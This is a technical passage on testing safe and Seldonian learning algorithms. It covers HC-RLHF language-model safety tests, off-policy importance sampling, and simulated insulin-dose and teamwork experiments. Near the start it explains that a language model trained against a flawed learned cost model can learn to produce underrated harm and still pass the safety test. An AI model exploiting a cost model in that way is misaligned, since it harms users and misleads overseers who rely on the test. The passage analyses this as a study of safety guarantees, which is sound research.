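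The researchers estimated the failure rate with the smallest of their three language models, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They ran 30 trials with resampled training sets of 1,000 prompts and δ = 0.10, and treated the average cost on a large held-out set of prompts as the true cost. Every candidate passed the safety test and none was unsafe. With no failures in 30 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5 per cent, just below δ. A larger experiment would be expensive because each trial involves training a language model.

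As in the line-fitting problem, the lack of failures may be due more to cautious candidate selection than to the safety test. During training, HC-RLHF adds a deliberately large margin to the estimated cost, equal to four times the usual margin for the current batch of prompts plus twice the usual margin for the safety data. Testing some unsafe candidates would be more informative, and wouldn't require training new models if the researchers kept earlier, less safe versions.

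In a second experiment, the researchers lowered the cost threshold in steps from 0 to −12 and compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that has no safety test. They used a model with 3 billion parameters, 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. HC-RLHF produced a safe model at all five thresholds, while Safe RLHF produced an unsafe one at the two strictest. The researchers ran only one trial at each threshold, which they note isn't enough to estimate a failure rate.

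All these results measure safety with a learned cost model, which is also used to train the language model, run the safety test and provide the ground truth for judging that test. If the cost model underrates some kind of harm, the language model can learn to produce that harm, pass the test and count as a success in the experiment. More trials won't reveal this error. The guarantee also covers only the average cost, so it allows some harmful responses. The cost model classified 97 to 99 per cent of responses as safe.

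The threshold of zero is also arbitrary, because the cost model learned only from the difference in cost between two responses. Adding 5 to every cost would fit people's comparisons equally well, but it could change a language model's classification from safe to unsafe. Safe RLHF used extra training terms to push costs up for harmful responses and down for harmless ones, but HC-RLHF left these terms out. An experimenter could fix this by having people label a sample of responses as harmful or harmless and setting the threshold from those labels.

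The researchers did use one outside judge, GPT-4, to compare the two models' responses to 100 new prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful on 46 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29, with 25 ties. If the two methods were equally harmless, a split at least this uneven would happen about 6 per cent of the time. GPT-4 only compared the models with each other, so its answers can't show whether either one meets an absolute limit on harm.

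## Generating episodes to test reinforcement learning

An experimenter can test a loan model on people already on file. This doesn't work for an algorithm that makes a sequence of decisions, because each decision affects what happens next. UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics* explains that a different solution would have produced different data.

Suppose the records come from a tutoring program that chose an exercise or a video for each lesson of a course and rarely gave three exercises in a row. A new program that nearly always chooses exercises would often put students in that position, but the records contain few such students. Resampling can only repeat those few, so the experimenter has to run the new program, usually in a simulator.

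Reinforcement learning deals with such sequences. At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a numerical reward. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one complete run, such as one student's course, and its return is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards discounted. The expected return of a policy π is

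J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …],

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

The behaviour policy is the policy that produced the recorded episodes. The Seldonian Toolkit's algorithms learn only from these episodes, so they can improve an existing policy but can't supply the first one. They also need the probability that the behaviour policy would take each recorded action.

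### New episodes for every trial

For reinforcement learning, the Experiments library generates episodes instead of resampling rows. The Seldonian Toolkit documentation and tutorials describe four steps:

1. Run the behaviour policy in the simulator to make a new dataset for each trial, with as many episodes as the original dataset.
2. For each data size, take the first part of every trial's dataset.
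3. Run the whole algorithm on those episodes, including the safety test.
4. If the algorithm returns a policy, run that policy in the simulator for a further set of episodes. Use them to estimate its return and to check the constraint.

A trial that ends in NSF skips the last step. Because the trials don't share a base dataset, a single unrepresentative sample can't distort all of them, but an unrealistic simulator could still distort every trial.

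The procedure involves two estimates of the same policy's return, which are easy to confuse.

| | Safety test | Experimenter's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy produced the episodes | The behaviour policy | The returned policy |
| How the estimate works | Importance sampling | Plain average of the returns |
| Available before anyone uses the policy | Yes | Only with a simulator |

Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial H* blurs this distinction when it says that the default ground truth comes from rerunning the behaviour policy. Its own outline of the experiment correctly runs the returned policy.

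### Estimating a policy's return from old episodes

The safety test has to estimate the return of a policy that nobody has run. Importance sampling does this by reweighting the recorded episodes, as ELF did for single predictions. For an episode with T actions, the estimate is

return × [π_new(a₁) / π_b(a₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T) / π_b(a_T)],

where π_new(aₜ) and π_b(aₜ) are the probabilities that the new policy and the behaviour policy give to the recorded action, given what the agent observed at that step. The product of the ratios is the importance weight.

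Suppose the tutoring course has two lessons. The behaviour policy chooses between an exercise and a video by coin toss, while the new policy chooses an exercise with probability 0.8. The return is the number of points a student gains on a test.

| Lessons | Points gained | Probability, old | Probability, new | Weight | Weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two exercises | 10 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 2.56 | 25.6 |
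| One of each | 4 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| Two videos | 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0 |

The old policy's expected return is 0.25 × 10 + 0.50 × 4 = 4.5 points. Averaging the weighted returns over the old policy's episodes gives 0.25 × 25.6 + 0.50 × 2.56 = 7.68, which is the new policy's expected return. This works only if the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new policy might take.

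The estimate is right on average but noisy. The weighted returns have a standard deviation of 10.4 points, compared with 3.2 for returns from running the new policy. The safety test therefore needs about 11 times as many episodes to reach the same precision as the experimenter gets by running the new policy.

### Why long episodes lower the solution rate

The noise grows quickly with the number of decisions because the ratios multiply. In the tutoring example, the ratio for each lesson is 1.6 or 0.4 with equal probability, so its average square is (1.6² + 0.4²)/2 = 1.36. After T lessons, the variance of the weight is 1.36^T − 1.

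To see the effect on the solution rate, imagine that every student gains exactly one point whatever the program does, and that the constraint requires an average of at least 0.8. Every policy is then safe. With δ = 0.05, a t test subtracts about 1.645 standard errors from the estimate, so it passes the new policy half the time when that margin equals 0.2. The number of safety episodes this takes is roughly

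(1.645 / 0.2)² × (1.36^T − 1).

| Lessons per course | Safety episodes for a 50% solution rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 60 |
| 10 | 1,400 |
| 20 | 32,000 |
| 50 | 320 million |

The last figures are only rough, because the normal approximation is poor when a few episodes dominate the average. With 20 lessons, the median weight is about 0.01, and the 0.6 per cent of episodes with at least 16 exercises contribute, on average, 63 per cent of the estimate.

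In *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) proved that the mean squared error can grow as fast as 2^H, where H is the number of decisions. A common variant that accepts some bias to lower variance has the same problem. They proposed building both policies from options, short routines of several actions. If the new policy changes only how often it chooses each routine, and each routine lasts at least three steps, the exponent falls to a third of H. This helps only if the behaviour policy was already built from options.

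Another remedy is per-decision importance sampling, which the toolkit also offers. It multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, because later actions can't change an earlier reward. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) showed in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that this doesn't always lower the variance. In one of their two-step examples the variance falls from 0.54 to 0.45, but in another it rises from 0.12 to 0.24. The method is sure to help when episodes with large weights also tend to have large weighted rewards, which Liu and colleagues expect when the new policy is close to the best one.

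The choice of bound matters even more here than for loans. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) used 100,000 episodes of mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill. Each episode had at most 20 steps, with returns scaled to between 0 and 1. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible value was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality depends on the largest possible value, so it gave a 95 per cent lower bound of about minus 5.8 million.

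Their own inequality gave a lower bound of 0.154. It caps every weighted return at a threshold, and a threshold of around 100 worked best in this problem. Capping cannot raise the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. They chose the threshold using a twentieth of the episodes and computed the bound from the rest.

An experimenter can check for problems by looking at the weights, which should average 1. According to Seldonian Toolkit's *experiments.generate_plots.RLPlotGenerator*, the library can plot the mean weight for each trial. A mean far below 1 suggests that the data contain too few of the episodes that matter most, but a mean near 1 is less informative because the estimate can still be noisy.

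### The 3-by-3 gridworld

The toolkit's introductory experiment uses a grid of nine cells with four possible actions in each. The policy has one adjustable number θ for each combination of cell and action, 36 in all, and turns them into probabilities with the softmax formula:

π(o, a) = exp(θ_{o,a}) / Σ exp(θ_{o,a′}),

where o is the observed cell, a is an action and the sum runs over all four actions a′. The behaviour policy sets every θ to zero, so each action has probability 0.25. Raising one θ to 1 would give that action a probability of 0.475 and the other three 0.175 each.

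The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return, with γ = 0.9, subject to

J(π) ≥ −0.25, with δ = 0.05.

The developers chose −0.25 because it was roughly the behaviour policy's average return over 10,000 separate episodes. The safety test uses ordinary importance sampling and a t bound, so the algorithm is quasi-Seldonian.

The experiment used 10 data sizes from about 5 to 1,000 episodes, with 20 trials at each. The developers ran every returned policy for 1,000 new episodes. The average return rose steadily with the amount of data. The algorithm sometimes returned NSF when data were scarce, but it returned a policy in all 20 trials at about 1,000 episodes. None of the returned policies broke the constraint.

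Twenty trials are too few to confirm the guarantee. An algorithm that failed on 5 per cent of datasets would have a 36 per cent chance of showing no failures in 20 trials, and the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate after such a result is 14 per cent. The limit is higher at the smaller data sizes because the tutorial uses the conditional failure rate, the share of returned policies that are unsafe, which excludes trials that return no policy.

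The lack of failures is also less impressive than it would be in the line-fitting problem, where the objective pushed solutions towards the limit. Here the objective and the constraint both reward a high return, so a search that improves the policy also moves it away from the limit. The experiment had no comparison algorithm without a safety test, so we can't tell whether the test prevented any failures.

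The developers warn that the failure rate could exceed δ with about 10 episodes or fewer, because the t bound is unreliable with so few. Negative returns make this worse. If the safety data contain three episodes and the candidate policy almost never takes the actions in them, all three weights are close to zero, so the weighted returns are close to zero and have almost no spread. The t bound is then also near zero, which is above −0.25, so the candidate passes regardless of its true return.

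A designer can prevent this by subtracting the lowest possible return from every return and from the threshold. Having no relevant episodes then counts as the worst outcome instead of a good one. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* achieves the same effect by scaling returns to between 0 and 1.

### Constraints relative to the behaviour policy

The gridworld constraint requires the new policy to be at least as good as the old one. In general, such a constraint has

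g(π) = J(π_b) − J(π).

NSF then means keeping the behaviour policy, which satisfies the constraint by definition. The return in g can differ from the one that the algorithm maximises. UMass Amherst also describes a version in which the user labels undesirable outcomes in the records, such as dangerously low blood sugar. The algorithm must then not make those outcomes more frequent than under the current policy.

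The simplest implementation replaces J(π_b) with a number estimated in advance. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, a tutorial on insulin doses, uses a threshold of −5.4, estimated from 5,000 simulated days under the initial treatment. The algorithm guarantees an expected return of at least −5.4, which is slightly different from guaranteeing that a new treatment is no worse than the initial one. If the initial treatment's true value were −5.38, a new treatment at −5.39 would be worse but still count as safe.

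The alternative is to estimate the difference directly, using

(weight − 1) × return

for each recorded episode. Its average is the improvement, J(π) − J(π_b). In the two-lesson course, these values have a standard deviation of 7.2 points, compared with 10.4 for the weighted returns. The safety test therefore needs about half as many episodes. The gain is larger when the new policy is close to the old one, because the weights are then close to 1 and most of the noise cancels.

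A relative constraint changes how to interpret the three quantities:

- The solution rate is the probability that the algorithm changes the policy. A low rate may mean that data are scarce, but it may also mean that the old policy is hard to improve. If the old policy is already the best available, NSF is the ideal result.
- The joint failure rate is the probability that running the algorithm makes things worse.
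- The performance of an NSF trial is J(π_b), because the old policy is the fallback, so the experimenter can average over all the trials.

The toolkit averages performance only over the policies an algorithm returns. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) instead plotted the initial policy's performance when the algorithm never changed the policy.

### How many evaluation episodes

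The number of episodes needed to judge a policy against a fixed threshold is (1.96σ / η)², the same formula used for evaluation points in a synthetic problem. Here σ is the standard deviation of the returns and η is the policy's distance from the threshold. Comparing the policy with the old one by running both requires twice as many episodes for each, because both averages are noisy. The table assumes that σ is 0.5 for both policies.

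| Difference to detect | Against a fixed threshold | Against the old policy, separate seeds | Against the old policy, shared seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 380 | 770 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 9,600 | 19,000 | 1,900 |
| 0.001 | 960,000 | 1.9 million | 190,000 |

The last column assumes a correlation of 0.9 between the two policies' returns when they use the same random seeds.

If the gridworld's returns had this spread, the tutorial's 1,000 evaluation episodes could show whether a policy was above or below the threshold only if it was at least 0.03 away. That is precise enough for a policy much better than random, but not for one that barely differs from the old policy. The threshold would be uncertain by about 0.01, so evaluating policies more precisely than that would barely help determine whether they were better than the old one. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* used between 10,000 and 100,000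 evaluation episodes, depending on the problem. Because it scaled the returns to between 0 and 1, their standard deviation was at most 0.5, and 10,000 episodes were enough to detect a difference of about 0.01.

Evaluation can take more computing than learning. In the toolkit's insulin example, generating episodes was the bottleneck, and the developers spread that work over 46 processor cores. They ran each returned policy for 2,000 simulated days. An experimenter can reduce the computing needed by running long evaluations only on policies that a shorter evaluation places close to the threshold.

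Shared seeds (common random numbers) help when comparing two policies if each random number has the same effect under both. In a diabetes simulator, both policies could face the same meals at the same times, and most of the variation between days would cancel. In a gridworld where every move succeeds, only the choice of actions is random after the start. Once the two policies are in different cells, the same random number can lead to unrelated moves, so the correlation between their results may be weak.

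If the environment and the policy's choices use separate streams of random numbers, the meals stay matched even when one policy makes an extra choice. The evaluation seeds must also differ from those that generated the training episodes. An algorithm may have chosen a policy because it suited the training meals, and evaluating it on the same meals would make the policy look better than it is.

Shared seeds don't help when the experimenter compares a policy's performance with a fixed number such as −0.25, because there is no second run to pair with the first.

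### Bootstrapping recorded episodes without a simulator

A school with 1,000 recorded courses and no simulator can still run part of the experiment by drawing whole courses at random with replacement and running the algorithm on each resampled dataset. It shouldn't draw single lessons, because the lessons in a course affect each other.

This estimates the solution rate without any further data. To estimate performance and failure rates, the school also needs the true return of each policy the algorithm returns, and without running the policies it has to estimate that by importance sampling too. In the resampled population, a policy's "true" return is its average weighted return over the 1,000 recorded courses.

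This works less well for longer courses. With two lessons, the standard error of that average is about 0.33 points, so the school can easily tell a policy worth 7.68 points from one worth 4.5. With 20 lessons and a return that is always 1, the standard error is 0.68, and the school couldn't confirm that a policy meets a limit of 0.8. With 50 lessons, 58 per cent of the correct average comes from courses with at least 40 exercises, and 1,000 records have about a 1 per cent chance of containing any such course. If the records contain none, every resample will lack them too, and the experiment could show estimates that agree closely with each other but are badly wrong.

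Like a lender with held-out records, the school needs to keep some courses out of the resampling and use them to judge the returned policies. Even then, it can't evaluate a choice that the old policy never made in a given situation, because the records don't show what that choice would have done.

Bootstrapping can also provide the bound inside the safety test. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* resamples the weighted returns 2,000 times and sets a lower bound from the spread of the resulting averages, with a correction for skew. In simulations with a skewed distribution of positive values, this bound was wrong about 5 per cent of the time, as intended, for samples of 20 to 2,000 values. In small samples, the t bound was wrong less often than this. An unusually large value makes a sample's average too high but also increases its spread, which lowers the bound. Large weights on negative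 returns would have the opposite effect and could make the t bound unsafe.

Another option is to build a simulator from the records. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* did this with data from a large company's website. The simulator described each visitor with 31 numbers, and the policy chose between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times. When the choices were random, about 0.38 per cent of the advertisements led to a click. A fitted simulator lets the experimenter run any policy for as many episodes as needed, but the simulated responses to sequences of advertisements the company never tried are guesses.

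*PERRY* (2025) describes a way to combine recorded episodes with augmented data and still obtain valid confidence intervals for a new policy's return. In tests on simulators for robotics, healthcare and inventory management, and on real hospital records, its intervals consistently contained the ground truth, while those of earlier methods did not. Using such an interval in the safety test could reduce the number of recorded episodes the test needs.

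## What simulated trials of safe reinforcement learning have found

Thomas and colleagues tested their reinforcement learning algorithm on insulin doses for type 1 diabetes, a condition in which the body makes too little insulin. Injecting too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which harms health over time, while injecting too much can make it fall low enough to cause confusion, coma or death. The researchers wanted the algorithm to improve a simulated patient's treatment without making low blood sugar more common.

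### The insulin-dose calculator

Before a meal, the patient works out a dose with the formula

dose = carbohydrate in the meal / CR + (blood sugar − target) / CF.

CR is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and CF is how far one unit lowers blood sugar. The target blood sugar was 108 mg/dL. If the patient has a blood sugar of 168 mg/dL and is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate, the dose is 6 + 4.8 = 10.8 units with CR = 10 and CF = 12.5, and 13.1 units with CR = 8.5 and CF = 10. For the patient in this experiment, the first pair is close to the best possible and the second often causes low blood sugar.

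The patient was "adult#003" in T1DMS, a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials of diabetes treatments. Each episode was one day, with three meals of random size at random times. The researchers assumed a doctor had chosen ranges of 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF. The behaviour policy drew a new pair from these ranges each day. The two ranges form a rectangle of possible pairs, and a solution was a smaller rectangle inside it, from which the patient would draw future pairs. There were 27 candidates, each with a quarter of the original area.

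The policy makes only one decision a day, so the estimate doesn't need a long product of importance weights. The estimate for a candidate is the average over the days on which the pair fell inside its rectangle, about 19 days out of 75. The researchers reduced the noise further by using predictions from an imperfect model of the patient as a control variate.

The return penalised the squared distance of blood glucose from 108 mg/dL at each minute, with twice the penalty below the target as above it. The constraint used only the penalty for being below the target, and its expected value had to be no worse than under the doctor's range, with δ = 0.05.

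This algorithm tests all 27 candidates on the same days, without splitting the data. It computes 28 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the current treatment, and gives each a 28th of δ. This makes the margins about 1.5 times as wide as when testing a single candidate, and matching the single-candidate width takes about 2.2 times as much data. Setting half the data aside for candidate selection would have increased the data needed by about as much. The algorithm is quasi-Seldonian because it uses t bounds. Of the candidates that pass, it selects the one with the highest estimated return.

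The baseline made the same estimates for the same 27 candidates and returned the one with the highest estimated return, without checking the constraint.

### Results for one simulated patient

The researchers ran 200 trials with each amount of data, from 5 days to a year, and simulated each returned treatment for 500 more days. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to change the treatment with about a month of data and always changed it with about 180 days. It never returned a treatment that made low blood sugar worse. The baseline always changed the treatment, and with little data it often made low blood sugar worse.

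The algorithm had no failures in 200 trials, which puts its failure rate below 1.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The experiment therefore supports the 5 per cent guarantee for this patient and this starting range. At the smallest data sizes, the algorithm avoided failures mostly by returning No Solution Found (NSF). The control variate also helped, since without it the algorithm sometimes returned harmful treatments, though still in well under 5 per cent of trials.

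Judging each treatment on 500 days leaves some error, because daily returns vary a lot compared with the differences between treatments. Since only 27 solutions are possible, the researchers could have reduced this error by simulating each one for 100,000 days and looking up the answer for every trial. That would have taken 2.7 million simulated days, while simulating 500 days for every trial at every data size can take up to 7.3 million.

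The baseline's failure rate fell to about 5 per cent at around 75 days of data, roughly when the quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to return solutions frequently. Thomas and colleagues conclude that the guarantee requires little extra data. With more than 75 days of data, the baseline was also about as safe as the user required, but a patient using it would have had no way to know this.

More data made the baseline safe because the return already penalised low blood sugar heavily. In another experiment, the researchers instead required that the treatment not increase the time the patient spent with high blood sugar, above 180 mg/dL. This constraint conflicted with the return, since every candidate that improved the return also increased that time. The baseline still broke the constraint with a full year of data, while the quasi-Seldonian algorithm returned NSF in every trial, which Thomas and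 colleagues call ideal behaviour. This experiment is better evidence for a separate constraint than the main one, because more data would not have made the baseline safe.

The extra experiments covered three other constraints, a wider starting range and all ten adults in the simulator, with only 32 trials each. Thomas and colleagues report failure rates well below 5 per cent for every patient, but even no failures in 32 trials would only show that a patient's rate is below 8.9 per cent. Pooling the ten patients gives 320 trials, and no failures in those would show that the average rate is below 1 per cent. But the average would also be below 1 per cent if one patient had a failure rate of 9 per cent and the other nine had none.

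These failure rates don't measure the risk to the patient while the data is being collected. The patient has to use randomly chosen settings for months, including some that cause low blood sugar. The guarantee covers only the treatment the algorithm returns. Thomas and colleagues note that some variation in the settings is essential, since the algorithm can't evaluate settings the patient never tried.

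### The toolkit's version

The Seldonian Toolkit's developers built a similar experiment with simglucose, an open-source approximation of a 2008 simulator. Simglucose has 30 virtual patients, but many of them reach impossible blood sugar levels within hours under any reasonable settings. The developers chose patient adult#008, whose blood sugar was less volatile.

| | Thomas and colleagues | Seldonian Toolkit |
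|---|---|---|
| Starting range | CR 8.5–11, CF 10–15 | CR 5–15, CF 15–25 |
| Possible solutions | 27 rectangles, a quarter of the area | Any square with a third of the area |
| Use of the data | All days test every candidate | Half for the search, half for the safety test |
| Trials per data size | 200 | 100 |
| Evaluation days per solution | 500 | 2,000 |
| Days of data before it always returned a solution | About 180 | About 1,000 |
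| Harmful treatments returned | None | None |

The developers first let the search choose a rectangle of any size, but it kept shrinking the rectangle until only a few unusually good days were left inside. Penalising small rectangles didn't fully solve this, so they fixed the area. Their failure curve counts trials that passed the safety test and then broke the constraint. With none in 100 trials, the failure rate is below 3 per cent, which is within the limit of δ = 0.05.

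However, the initial treatment was easy to improve on. In the tutorial's code, the penalty for low blood sugar rises with the fifth power of the distance from the target (the printed formula leaves out the power). It reaches 29 at 36 mg/dL, where the program stops the simulation. The initial treatment averaged −5.4, the score a patient would get by spending nearly a fifth of every day at 36 mg/dL. Low blood sugar also accounted for almost 90 per cent of the total penalty, so the objective and the constraint largely overlapped. As in the first experiment, the baseline broke the constraint with up to 100 days of data but not with more.

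The developers say the approach also works for the simulator's other patients, but the tutorial gives no results for them. It also warns that policy improvement is ineffective for many of these patients, which is hard to reconcile with the developers' claim.

### Comparing confidence bounds

The diabetes algorithm is based on *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, which allowed only one constraint, a minimum expected return. Thomas and colleagues chose a t bound for the diabetes algorithm because their earlier strict algorithms often needed large amounts of data, while those using t and bootstrap bounds had returned policies with much less. The error rates from the 2015 simulations with skewed data are for the bounds alone. An algorithm's failure rate also depends on how often it tests an unsafe policy.

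*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) compared a strict bound with a t bound in full trials. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent cooperates with teammates it has not coordinated with beforehand, such as warehouse robots that run another company's software. The algorithm gets recorded episodes, a few candidate policies and a list of the ways its teammates might behave. It identifies the kind of teammate in the recordings and builds a model of the environment. It then combines the model's predictions with importance sampling to estimate how well each candidate policy would perform. This "doubly robust" estimate is right on average even if the model is wrong, as long as the behaviour policy is known.

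The trials used three games. In Chain World, three agents move along a chain of ten states only when they all choose the same action. In a two-player version of blackjack, cards are drawn only when both players choose the same move. In level-based foraging, players combine their strength to collect food. The constraint was a minimum level of agreement in the first two games and a minimum return in the third. The researchers set the limits so that some candidates were unsafe, including three of the four in blackjack. The unsafe candidates make the experiment a harder test of the bound than the line-fitting problem, where the search mostly produced safe candidates.

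The algorithm never returned an unsafe policy in Chain World or foraging. In blackjack, the version with the t bound occasionally returned one on very small datasets. The strict version, which uses an empirical Bernstein inequality, never did, but it was also less likely to return any policy. Both versions needed at least 5,000 blackjack episodes to return policies regularly.

The next table gives the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate when no run fails. The last column is more relevant because the researchers collected data with several behaviour policies, and the guarantee should hold for each.

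| Game | δ | Runs per data size | Limit, all runs pooled | Limit, one behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain World | 15% | 60 | 4.9% | 13.9% |
| Blackjack | 5% | 80 | 3.7% | 13.9% |
| Level-based foraging | 5% | 30 | 9.5% | 25.9% |

Only Chain World had enough runs to confirm the guarantee for each behaviour policy. In blackjack, the strict version's results support a failure rate below 5 per cent when averaged over the four behaviour policies. The foraging experiment is too small to support either conclusion.

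The strict version also needs this kind of testing, because its proof, as printed, does not establish the strict guarantee. The proof requires values that are never negative, so Zorzi and colleagues add a constant, which they calculate by assuming that importance weights never exceed 1. But a weight exceeds 1 whenever the new policy is more likely than the old one to take the recorded actions, as with the weight of 2.56 in the tutoring example.

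A baseline that ignored the constraint showed the same pattern as in the diabetes experiments. In foraging, where the constraint was on the return itself, the baseline stopped producing unsafe policies at about 5,000 episodes. In Chain World, where the highest reward doesn't require the most agreement, it produced unsafe policies in 10 to 25 per cent of runs, depending on the amount of data.

The solution rate depended heavily on how the data had been collected. In blackjack and foraging, the algorithm rarely returned a policy when the behaviour policy chose fewer than about 30 per cent of its actions at random. With plain per-decision importance sampling instead of the doubly robust estimate, the algorithm returned policies for only one behaviour policy in the whole study, so this version's perfect safety record is almost no evidence about its bound.

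### Baseline bootstrapping and the worst runs

Another approach keeps the old policy only where data are scarce, instead of returning NSF for the whole policy. Laroche and colleagues introduced it in 2019 as safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, where the baseline is the old policy. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) explain the rule in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. If an action appears in the data no more than a set number of times in a given state, the new policy takes it with the same probability as the old one. The algorithm gives the remaining probability to the action that looks best among those recorded more often.

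Suppose the old policy chooses actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the records contain 40, 12 and 2 examples of them. If the minimum is more than 3 examples, C keeps its 0.2. If B looks better than A, B gets 0.8 and A gets nothing.

The guarantee has the form

Pr(J(new) ≥ J(old) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ζ is a permitted loss. A small ζ requires far more examples of each action than most datasets contain. In practice, researchers choose the minimum count by trial and error and accept whatever ζ follows from it. A new policy can then be worse than the old one without violating the guarantee, so counting violations may not reveal much.

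Galesloot and colleagues instead ran each experiment 1,000 times and reported the average return and the average over the worst ten runs. The second average reflects how bad the failures are, which a failure rate does not. Suppose the old policy's return is 10 and two algorithms each do worse than this in 20 of 1,000 runs. In those runs, one algorithm's policies get a return of 9.9 and the other's get −50. Both algorithms have a failure rate of 2 per cent, but their worst-ten averages are 9.9 and −50.

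The average return of the ten worst runs can sometimes also put an upper bound on the failure rate. If that average is at least as high as the old policy's return, at most nine of the 1,000 runs can have fallen below the old policy's return, and the true failure rate is below 1.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If the average is lower, it could reflect one terrible run or hundreds of slightly bad ones, so the experimenter should also report how many runs fell below the old policy's return. The average can also miss rare disasters. A disaster that happens on one dataset in 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in an experiment of this size.

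### Adding a shield

Baseline bootstrapping assumes that the old policy is safe. Galesloot and colleagues drop this assumption by adding a shield, which blocks actions that are too likely to lead to an unsafe state. Shields normally require a known model of the environment, but this one uses recorded data. It requires knowledge of which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, but not how likely the transitions are. The shield calculates a range for each transition probability, then uses the worst combination of values within those ranges. With probability at least 0.9, every range contains the true value.

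The shield improved results most when data were scarce. In a simplified Pacman game with 118,000 states, the worst ten shielded runs did better on average than all unshielded runs did on average, at every dataset size. In Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it to reach a goal, shielded policies trained on little data mostly avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal. Unshielded policies also failed to reach the goal, and sometimes fell in.

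A thousand runs would have been enough to test the stated probability, since even 80 failures would put the upper limit on the failure rate below 10 per cent. But Galesloot and colleagues don't report how often the shield allowed an action that was actually unsafe. They judge safety by whether the return is negative, because only unsafe states have negative rewards. A negative return does show that a policy is sometimes unsafe, but a policy with a positive return can be unsafe too. If the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into a hole, a policy that falls into a hole 10 per cent of the time and otherwise reaches the goal averages 0.8. The researchers had the true transition probabilities for all four problems, so they could have counted the violations directly.

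One problem has 50 states, four actions in each, and up to 800 transition probabilities to estimate. By the published formula, the range around each estimate is ±0.1 after about 480 examples of an action, but after three examples it covers every value from 0 to 1. With so little data, many states probably have no action that meets the safety threshold. The program then allows the actions that come closest, and the theorem doesn't cover those cases. The shield's biggest improvements may therefore come from cases outside its guarantee.

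The shield also applies the threshold to each action separately, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. If the permitted risk is 20 per cent, the shield allows an action with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, provided the agent can avoid any further risk afterwards. An agent that takes three such actions in a row has a 27 per cent chance of disaster, even though the shield allowed each one.

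### From a simulator to a real patient

A failure rate measured in a simulator holds for that simulator. The safety test does not depend on the simulator, because a real patient would run it on their own recorded days. The simulated trials are evidence that the t bound is accurate enough, and they give an estimate of how many days of data the patient will need. For a real person, the bound could be too inaccurate or the estimate could be wrong.

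The two diabetes experiments suggest that the data requirement is less reliable than the safety result. Neither experiment produced a harmful treatment, but one algorithm needed about 180 days of data to return a solution every time, and the other needed about 1,000. The experiments used different algorithms, starting ranges and simulators, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the simulators.

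The t bound may be unreliable if real days are less independent than simulated ones, for example because an illness can cause a run of bad days. Suppose the correlation between one day's result and the next is 0.5, and that it halves with each further day. The days inside a candidate's rectangle are about four days apart on average, which weakens the effect, but the variance of their average result is still 1.5 times what the t formula assumes. If a treatment is exactly at the limit, a test meant to pass it 5 per cent of the time would pass it about 9 per cent of the time.

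Testing more simulated patients helps show whether the result depends on one person's metabolism. The number of patients limits this evidence, however many trials each one gets. If the ten adults in T1DMS were a random sample, and the guarantee were known to hold for all of them, it could still fail for up to 26 per cent of the population they came from, at 95 per cent confidence. With 30 patients, the limit would be 9.5 per cent.

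The experimenter can also vary the simulated conditions. Thomas and colleagues recommend that simulations before any clinical use include physical activity and a more realistic delay between an injection and its measured effect. Simulating errors in carbohydrate counting would also be useful, since a patient who mistakes 60 grams for 75 takes 1.5 units too much insulin at CR = 10. Reporting a failure rate for each condition is better than reporting an average, because a real patient may live with the worst condition all the time.

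These variations cover only what the simulator can represent. To check the simulator itself, a researcher can run it with a real patient's past doses and meals and compare the results with the patient's records. The comparison needs to cover the average blood sugar, how extreme the worst days are and whether they cluster, because the t bound depends on all three. Rare events are hard to check this way. If a patient has a severe low once every 200 days, there is a 69 per cent chance that 75 days of records contain none, and a simulator without such events would then appear to fit.

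Errors in the simulator matter more if the designer also uses it to choose or certify the treatment. A guarantee then requires a bound on the simulator's error. Suppose the simulated and real penalties differ by at most 0.02 for every treatment the algorithm might return. Then a treatment is safe in reality if its simulated penalty is at least 0.02 below the permitted level. This bound is hard to justify because it must cover treatments that nobody has tried and must hold for as long as the patient uses the treatment, even if their weight, habits or health change.

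Trials on real people would avoid the simulator, but they are slow. If researchers ran the algorithm once for each of 59 patients and none ended up with a worse treatment, they could infer that the average failure rate is below 5 per cent. But they would need a long time to determine whether each patient's new treatment was worse than the old one. If the difference between the two is a tenth of the day-to-day standard deviation, this takes about 770 days on each treatment, or more than four years per patient.
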